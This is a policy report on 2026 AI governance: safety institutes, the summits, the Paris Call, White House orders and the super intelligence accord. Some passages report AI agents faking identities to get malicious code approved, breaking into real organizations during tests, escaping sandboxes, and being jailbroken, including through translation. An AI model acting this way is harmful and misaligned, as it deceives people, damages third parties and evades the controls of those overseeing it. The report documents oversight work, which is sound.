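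None of these accounts describes an institute stopping or delaying a release. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws around the world. The British institute had access to Mythos and published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic had its own reasons for withholding the model, so there is little basis for crediting the institute with the decision.

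Test results can also affect companies that have no contact with an institute. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to take outdated systems offline and to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Peter Haigh, one of its senior technologists, said none of this advice was new but it had become more urgent. A retailer that has never used an OpenAI model might finally replace an old server because of the warning.

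### How large the institutes are

The British institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations teams. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion of publicly funded computing resources. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, nearly two years of the institute's current budget, for testing new systems and developing technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

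Even so, the institute has trouble competing for staff. Employees below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Several of the institute's leaders used to work at the developers whose models it tests, which brings expertise but can create conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, its chair and an early investor in Anthropic, sold his Anthropic shares after he joined the institute.

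The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. In November the centre still had no permanent leader.

Neither institute publishes a full list of what it has tested. The US centre said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, from January 2026, reports that the British institute had evaluated 22 anonymized models in 1.8 million attempts to break the models' safeguards or get them to do something illicit. These attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful responses or actions, roughly one in every 29. The American total counts evaluations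 and the British one counts models, so they aren't comparable, because an institute can evaluate the same model several times.

### The loss of access in September 2026

Critics have long warned that institutes depend on companies' goodwill. But the most serious challenge to the British institute's access came from the White House, which in September 2026 asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

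A senior US official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 and told it that only certain US organizations had access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but wrote that its "trusted relationships" with companies still allowed it to test some of the world's most capable models before release, including GPT-6 Astra.

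The institute regained at least some of the access it had lost fairly quickly. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). In November the institute was one of three outside organizations that tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before release (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

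A British law requiring access would only partly solve this problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would have much less influence over a model that an American company keeps within the United States, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The British institute's expertise gives companies a reason to cooperate voluntarily, but the institute can't overrule their home government.

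### Secrecy, independence and the lack of a veto

By January 2026 the British institute had published detailed evaluations of only two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a hospital choosing between two newer products had little official evidence with which to compare them. The institute has a good reason to keep some findings private, because a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. It has also combined results from two years of testing in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government says the report found that safeguards were improving, although every system the institute tested remained vulnerable. Those findings give the hospital a reason to be careful but don't help it choose between the products.

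The institute has since published more about individual models, including the Mythos and GPT-6.2 Astra results. The Trump administration, by contrast, told the US centre to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). But the centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released after that article appeared, so the halt seems not to have covered every model. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

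Some critics also doubt that the US centre can remain independent. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press that politicians might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but more money would not make the centre's results more trustworthy if officials could quietly change them.

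OpenAI and Anthropic objected that the British and American institutes use different methods, according to Raconteur. A developer may therefore have to prepare for two sets of tests whose results are hard to compare. Joint exercises within the international network could reduce this problem, but using identical tests everywhere could miss some weaknesses, since two teams with different methods may find different ones.

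The most basic criticism is that an institute can find a severe danger and still be unable to prevent a release. Sunak, who chose not to legislate when he created the British institute, now says that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hopes to help the industry develop practices that could later become formal standards.

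One argument for keeping testing separate from regulation is that engineers may speak more openly to researchers who want to help them than to inspectors who could block their product. But a government need not leave the release decision entirely to the company. A separate regulator could use the institute's findings, much as the American nuclear regulator used assessments from the industry's own safety body. The informal arrangement works best when a problem is easy to fix. It has not been publicly tested by a company refusing to cancel a profitable release that the institute wanted stopped.

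### When a test goes wrong

Testing dangerous abilities can cause harm. In August 2026 the British institute disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organizations during its cybersecurity tests. The agents used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the institute had given them internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. One agent created fake online identities while trying to persuade a human to approve malicious code, The Indian Express reported. Narayan said the attempts failed and the institute had stopped them quickly. He argued that the institute existed to discover this kind of behaviour.

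The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its work around the start of October. Staff tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how they designed them. Anthropic had also paused some evaluations that summer after finding that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The institute published its changes partly so that others doing similar work could use them. AI companies have the most to gain from copying them because they run many more of these tests than any government.

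## What did companies do when governments turned from safety to growth?

After Seoul, the summits' hosts asked less of companies on severe risks and more on investment and wider access to AI. Companies responded with data centres, new offices and funds, many of them in the host country. In New Delhi they also promised to publish data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Governments returned to severe risks in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents broke into real organizations' computer systems, but outside the summit series.

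### Paris: investment and an unchecked deadline

France organized the February 2025 summit around five themes, and safety came under only one, trust in AI. The governments that signed the closing statement set priorities such as narrowing the gap between countries with and without access to AI, preventing a few companies from dominating the market, and limiting AI's environmental impact. In the French text, published by the Gendarmerie nationale, they said the Bletchley and Seoul meetings had played a decisive part in strengthening cooperation on AI safety. They also noted the voluntary commitments companies had made at those meetings, but did not add to them.

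The Seoul signatories had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, but there is no sign that anyone there officially checked whether they had. The summit statement does not name the companies that had met the deadline, and the public tallies came from outside groups such as METR and the Midas Project. Mistral, which had not published a framework, announced that week that it would spend billions of euros on a data centre near Paris.

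The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address the harder questions about national security. Britain joined separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

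The largest announcements were about investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned private investment in French AI, much of it for data centres and from foreign investors such as the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian firm Brookfield. The European Commission announced a plan to mobilize €200 billion across the EU, including €150 billion from a group of companies and investors. Some of these projects would probably have gone ahead without a summit.

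Companies also helped set up new bodies. Google and Salesforce joined governments and charitable foundations in backing Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI projects that started with $400 million. OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox supported ROOST, a nonprofit that builds free tools for online safety, including tools to detect child sexual abuse material. A small company that can't afford its own detection system could use ROOST's, so ROOST might directly change how firms protect their users. It does not affect how a developer decides whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release.

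### What companies promised in New Delhi

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the two voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed them, as did the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, according to Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*.

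In the first commitment, companies agreed to analyse how people use their AI systems and publish the results in anonymized, aggregated form. A developer might report what share of requests involve writing software and how that share differs between India and Germany. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* reports that the data are meant to inform policy on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change. A labour ministry could use such figures to see which occupations were adopting AI before the effects appeared in employment statistics.

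The second commitment was to strengthen testing of AI systems in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts, especially in the Global South. A model that gives sound medical advice in English may misunderstand the same question in Marathi, or recommend a treatment that local clinics do not have. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call this the first commitment of its kind, but note that it is nonbinding. They credit it to years of research and advocacy by people working on language technology.

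Companies have flexibility in choosing the tools and evaluation methods they use to carry out both promises, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. That makes it easier for a small Indian developer to take part alongside Google. But if one company counts conversations and another counts users, or if each writes its own Marathi test, officials will have trouble comparing the results.

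The two commitments made no overt mention of earlier summits' efforts to coordinate action on AI risks (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*). A company could keep both without having a safety framework, and neither gives it a reason to delay releasing a model.

### Had the companies already started?

Several signatories were doing this work well before the summit. Anthropic began publishing its Economic Index, a series of reports on the tasks people use Claude for, in February 2025. Microsoft researchers released a study of conversations with the company's Copilot assistant that July, and OpenAI published a large study of how people use ChatGPT in September. Testing in Indian languages had also begun by November 2025, when OpenAI released IndQA, a set of questions about Indian culture and everyday life in 12 languages spoken in the country.

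India therefore seems to have asked the leading companies for things they already found useful. Usage reports help a developer understand its customers and attract attention from economists and journalists. Better performance in Hindi or Tamil helps it win users in a very large market. The commitments still have some value, since a public promise could keep a company publishing after the results become less flattering, for example if they begin to show employers using AI to replace workers.

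There is still little public evidence that the commitments have changed what companies publish. Another report from Anthropic or OpenAI would add almost no evidence, because both companies were already publishing them. A first report from a signatory that had never released such data would be much better evidence. So would several companies agreeing on common categories, or testing their models in languages that few paying customers speak.

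Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* argues for standardized monitoring, so that governments, researchers and communities can test and verify what AI systems do. This would demand more of companies than the promise they made in New Delhi, which lets each company decide what to measure.

### The deals made around the New Delhi summit

As in Paris, the investment announcements were far larger than anything companies promised on governance. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in Indian AI and related technology over two years. Fortune reported that the Indian conglomerate Reliance and its telecoms arm pledged $110 billion over seven years and the Adani Group pledged $100 billion for data centres by 2035. These pledges cover such different periods that they can't simply be added together or compared with Vaishnaw's total.

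Foreign companies made deals as well. OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of Tata Consultancy Services' data centre business, and Anthropic announced an office in Bengaluru after finding that India had become its second-largest market. Microsoft said it was on pace to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030. Google announced two funds of $30 million each, one for AI in government and one for AI in science.

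A host with so many potential customers has some power over AI companies, even if it has no frontier developer of its own. India used that power mainly to attract investment and to get models that work better for Indians. It could have asked the same companies to report on the promises they made in Seoul, but that might have spoiled an event at which its prime minister wanted to be photographed with their chief executives.

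### Did the summits lose their hold on safety practice?

Critics of the later summits have a fairly strong case. In Seoul, companies promised to stop developing or releasing a model if they could not control its risks. In Paris, no one officially checked whether they had published their plans for keeping that promise, and in New Delhi the companies made new promises about other matters. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune that people in the corridors discussed child safety, national security and loss of control with more urgency than ever, but that none of it reached the official outcome.

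White House official Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI," but the United States still endorsed the summit's declaration. It could probably do so because the declaration was nonbinding and contained little detail. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Perrigo that frontier AI comes almost entirely from the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, so other countries have little leverage to force a global conversation.

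Three days after governments published the New Delhi Declaration, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The company cited competition, and there is no evidence that the summit influenced the decision. But if the summits were still where companies answered for their safety promises, one might have expected the government that had just hosted Anthropic's chief executive to ask about the change.

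The later summits can be defended by looking at who attended them. Most countries have no frontier developer and little influence over one. Their governments need to know whether AI will work in their languages, whether it will take their citizens' jobs and whether they can afford it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a shift in the series from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley to AI's real-world impact in New Delhi. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing company Humane Intelligence, liked the Indian summit's slogan about welfare and happiness for all because it made human flourishing a credible subject for such a meeting. She thought no credible summit in the West would have used it.

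Testing models in more languages can also improve safety. Developers do much of their safety training and testing in English, and researchers have gotten models to answer dangerous requests by translating them into less common languages. A company that tests its safeguards in Zulu or Bengali may find weaknesses that matter everywhere, because an attacker can use any language. But the New Delhi commitment does not specifically require tests of safeguards, so a company could satisfy it by measuring only how well a model answers ordinary questions.

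The Indian government did not fully address the needs it emphasized, either. The technology lawyer Mishi Choudhary was still waiting for discussions of job losses, power supply and the effects on artists when the summit ended. India's enormous technology workforce may be especially exposed to AI coding tools, which executives at the summit were promoting. The usage data may eventually help show how exposed these workers are, but its value depends on companies publishing figures that could embarrass them.

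The critics seem right about what the summits asked of companies, but less right about safety practice as a whole. Testing institutes kept examining models, and new laws gave the largest developers a reason to keep their frameworks up to date. But companies no longer faced the regular deadline that had helped outsiders hold them to their commitments. Summit hosts could have kept that deadline and still asked for language tests, since the two requests hardly conflict.

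### The call by 22 leaders at the UN

Severe risks returned to the diplomatic agenda in 2026, largely because of what AI systems had done. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had carried out break-ins that summer. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked other organizations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In September, Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for AI development to slow down.

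On 21 September, during the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Twenty-two leaders signed it, representing the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore.

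The leaders first asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. In Seoul, companies had promised only to explain how outsiders took part, if at all. The leaders also asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

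The statement's demands go further than the Seoul commitments but have less backing. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, creates no testing regime and does not define the thresholds. No company signed it, and the leaders did not name any companies or set a date. It is unclear who would make the testing mandatory. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, were absent, as were Britain and France.

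The absent countries took different positions. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The British prime minister preferred to develop safety standards through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027 (ChannelNews, *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale*, 2026). France had called its own UN Security Council meeting on AI for 23 September. ChannelNews suggests that countries such as Britain and France may have wanted to lead their own initiatives.

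By now, AI companies were asking governments for international rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to the Security Council that states begin with narrow agreements everyone could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also wanted systems to verify that states keep their commitments, common standards for testing whether people could lose control of a model, and a way to report incidents that affect global security. In June, OpenAI had argued for an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*. The same month, Sam Altman told the G7 summit in Evian that safety should not be left to technology companies, Newsday (2026) reported.

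A company risks little by asking for an international body that its own government opposes. Still, these requests fit the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pause commitment, because an executive who sees little point in stopping alone has good reason to want rules that apply to everyone.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, when Macron hosted leaders and executives at the Élysée Palace, many of them by video. The call was separate from the 2025 summit. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries as signatories, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, also lists Sakana AI and reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China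 did not sign.

The signatories named the Seoul commitments as one of the foundations for their work, which the New Delhi signatories had not done. Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks. They also promised to build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Including these stages fills a gap in many older promises, which focused on public release even though an AI agent can do damage before then.

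| Document | Did companies sign? | Testing by outsiders | When a company should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Yes | Company explains how outsiders take part, "if at all" | When it cannot keep severe risks below thresholds it has set |
| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | Yes | Not covered | Not covered |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | No | Mandatory before release, with enough access for evaluators | Not specified |
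| Paris Call, November 2026 | Yes | Developers support it "where appropriate" | Must be able to shut a model down, but no shared rule on when |

Elsewhere in the Paris Call, all the signatories promised independent third-party evaluation and strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. In their own paragraph, the developers promised only to support independent evaluation where it is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and consistent with existing arrangements, so a company that already lets outsiders test its models may not have to change anything. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the agreement lacked teeth.

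A shutdown mechanism is also of limited use unless the company has decided when to use it. The Seoul signatories were supposed to specify this in their safety frameworks. Mistral still had no framework in June 2026, so when it signed in November, it committed to building a shutdown mechanism before it had published any conditions for using it.

France kept its growth agenda while pursuing the Paris Call. On 3 December, Macron and the Dutch prime minister announced that eight European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and Siemens, had pledged to work together on AI projects. The French presidency estimated that the projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Within a month, Macron had asked Mistral to help Europe catch up with American competitors and to accept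 new limits alongside two of them.

### What Switzerland plans to ask for in Geneva

The Swiss government's priorities for the 2027 summit are to promote AI as a source of prosperity and social progress and to encourage its safe and responsible use. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, said the meeting would build on New Delhi and continue discussions from the three summits before it. He also wants stable processes for international talks on AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Such processes could address a weakness of the series, since each host has so far been free to ignore what companies promised the previous one.

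The plans are less definite about companies. Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reports that the government hopes for concrete partnerships, targeted projects and lasting shared roadmaps. Unlike the hosts in Seoul, it has not announced a request for a specific document by a set date. To save money, it plans not to hold a meeting of heads of state and government, which may make the event less attractive to chief executives and reduce the pressure to arrive with a promise.

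Switzerland plans to ask the private sector to help pay for its 2027 AI summit. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reports that sponsors will not be allowed undue influence over the event. This rule would be easier to trust if the organizers published the list of sponsors and asked each AI company on it to report what it had done about its Seoul and New Delhi promises.

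## How does the US government steer AI companies without a general federal AI law?

The US government steers AI developers mainly through requests, backed by powers that Congress granted for other purposes, such as controlling exports and punishing deceptive business practices. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped most of what the federal government had asked of AI companies. In 2026 it asked for early access to their most capable models, forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its own, and got six companies to promise outside audits. So far these steps have more clearly affected when companies release models than how they check them.

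### How the agenda changed in 2025

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed binding reporting requirements on AI developers. According to SC Media's *4 takeaways from Biden administration's update to AI security goals*, his administration used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents power over industry for national defence, to make companies report safety test results for their most powerful systems to the Commerce Department. They also had to report computing clusters large enough to train such systems. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025.

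Three days later Trump signed an order that made American "dominance" in AI the government's aim. It required agencies to undo any actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with this aim, and gave White House advisers 180 days to write a plan. It placed no requirements on companies.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 had three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. It mostly eased regulatory pressure on companies. According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the plan called on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, to review investigations begun under Biden and to reconsider any past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce thousands of realistic customer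 reviews for people to post as their own.

The plan also called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. But the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) pointed out that it was unclear what would happen when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, or who would decide whether a company's safeguards were good enough. The administration still had not publicly answered either question when it faced such a model a year later.

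The main new demand on companies was political. Trump ordered agencies not to buy "woke" AI systems that distort their answers to favour causes such as diversity programmes, according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*. The order affected developers only when they sold to the government.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, so in December Trump tried to weaken those laws by executive order. FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI* describes the order's main tools: the attorney general would set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, the Commerce Department would list the laws it considered "onerous", and states that enforced certain laws could lose federal broadband money. The order again placed no requirements on companies, but it offered them the prospect of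 fewer state rules.

The federal government has been slow to free AI companies from state law. Pillsbury (2026) notes that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Trump had also told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state rules that alter a model's truthful answers. The FTC published a proposed statement in July 2026, but Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, found no meaningful argument in it for freeing companies from state law. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so developers still had to follow the laws in California and New York.

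### What the June 2026 order asks of developers

The administration changed course after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities. Officials drafted an order under which companies would voluntarily give the government up to 90 days of access to such models before release, and Trump invited executives to a signing on 21 May.

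Trump cancelled the signing hours beforehand. Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, formerly the president's AI adviser, had each called to object, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), which relays reporting by Semafor. They argued that even a voluntary 90-day review would slow American companies in their race with Chinese ones. The industry had pushed for a review of about two weeks, and the order Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days. OpenAI, however, had supported the original draft.

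*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access and work with them to choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

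The order's 30 days run up to a model's release to other trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as running up to its public release. The partner release may come well before the public launch, so a company that follows the order fully may have to finish a model, or a version close to the final one, considerably more than a month before most customers can use it. The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model would not qualify on the basis of being unusually good at helping people make biological weapons.

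Companies have no duty to take part. The order expressly does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) still thought the order significant, because it was the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release and it gave agencies new means of doing so.

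Sam Altman of OpenAI said Trump's AI order struck the right balance, and Google and Anthropic called it an important step, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called for its release, partly because members of Congress were trying to write their own rules for frontier AI. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, since a list of what the government checks could help an attacker. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify, because a developer that was not part of the talks cannot look up what the government will ask for, how long a review takes or how to dispute the result.

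### How the government got two models withdrawn

The government has also turned to export controls when a request to an AI company failed. In June 2026, Anthropic was offering two closely related models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, of which Fable 5 was open to the public. Officials tried to persuade the company to pause the release but failed, according to an official quoted by Axios. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary access, the Commerce Department used its power over exports instead.

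Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes Anthropic's account of the directive. The company had to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Export law normally concerns technology leaving the country, but a rule based on nationality also applies to foreign users in California. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching off the models for every customer, including Americans.

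The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak that Amazon had reported. Officials feared it would give unapproved users access to Fable's hacking abilities. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

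OpenAI had meanwhile planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. On 26 June it announced it would start with a small group of trusted partners, and Altman told users this was "at the request of the US government". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. The delay lasted about 12 days.

Accounts differ on whether the government approved the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean only that it told officials who they were. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes them as vetted by the government, and PYMNTS describes them as approved by it. If Stratfor and PYMNTS are right, officials were deciding which customers could buy an American product inside the United States, without any published rule for choosing them.

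These cases are stronger evidence of government influence than most of what followed the summits. OpenAI said it changed its launch because the government asked it to, and Anthropic withdrew products it had already released and wanted to keep selling. But neither case shows that the company changed its tests, its thresholds or the people who make its decisions.

### Does this amount to licensing?

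The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that, in practice, frontier developers now need government permission before they act. The think tank accepts that no single step created a licensing system. But the government has developed secret standards for models, helps decide who gets early access to models and has cleared at least one for public release. OpenAI could in theory have refused to limit GPT-5.6, but two weeks earlier it had seen the government shut down a competitor's products.

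The administration rejects this description. Its spokeswoman Liz Huston called the June order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. On this view, companies share models because they and the government both want to prevent attacks, and the action against Anthropic was a temporary response to a specific security problem. The order's ban on mandatory licensing and the short duration of the restrictions support that position.

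For the most capable models, the critics seem closer to the truth. A company that expects a refusal to cost it weeks of sales will treat a request as an instruction. In September the White House also got Anthropic to withhold a new model from the British testing institute, again without a public rule. But two companies' experience over one summer does not show that every developer needs approval, and no company has publicly refused a request and challenged the government in court.

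Some critics want the government to have more formal power over releases. Transformer argued that dangerous models probably need public oversight, but objected that officials had acted after the release and without agreed tests or thresholds. It noted that Anthropic itself wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, told Politico that the process was "almost vibes-based", and blamed the administration for not hiring the necessary experts earlier.

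A formal licensing law would at least specify what evidence a company must submit, how long officials had to answer and where the company could appeal. Without one, security decisions are difficult to distinguish from political ones. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress concedes that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that a president could use the same informal power to punish one company or favour its competitor.

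### What six companies signed in September

By September 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI models, the companies themselves were asking for more oversight. Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed the body in July and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

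Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House on 29 September, and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

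The 308-word accord describes four layers of "controls and audits". It originally had no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December, after its new Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, met representatives of the six companies. CNA (2026) and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) both list all the dates.

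| Layer | What the company should do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking | Announce a process and timetable by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
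| External auditor | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure someone fixes the problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Large banks use a similar arrangement. Managers run the controls, an internal team checks them, an outsider checks both, and directors hear about problems that managers might prefer to keep quiet. The layers depend on each other because an auditor can examine only the controls that a company has written down. An auditor who starts work in early January may find that the minimum standards do not exist yet.

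Lawyers found many gaps in the accord. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on who counts as independent, how an auditor should test a model or whether anyone must publish the results. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The directors on the committee must oversee repairs, but the accord does not specify how they should handle a severe problem, such as whether to delay a release. All six companies had at least promised in the Seoul commitments to stop if they could not control the risk.

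The accord's wording is also weak in places. A former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that a government lawyer would immediately strike out the accord's key phrase. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and nobody can prove that a belief is false. The ending is firmer. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signatories as writing there that their companies "are committed to doing this", whether or not a law ever requires it.

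### How much did the companies already do?

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical blog post, claims that every signatory of the AI Responsibility Accord already had all four layers. If so, the accord added nothing new. The claim is mostly plausible for internal controls and safety teams, which many developers already have, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Anthropic already hired an outsider once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures.

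The claim that all six of the accord's signatories had everything in place is less convincing for the other layers. When Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks in 2025, seven got zero for involving internal auditors. All six signatories were among the 12, so at least one of them scored zero. A company may have had auditors without mentioning them in its framework, or may have added some since, but the claim still needs better evidence than the blog offers.

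The companies' answers suggest some of the work was unfinished. In an Associated Press report carried by KSL in October, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was still finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors. Anthropic was bringing in independent evaluators, and Meta cited its efforts to improve how its board governs the company. Google said it already did appropriate testing. Nvidia and SpaceX's AI division did not reply.

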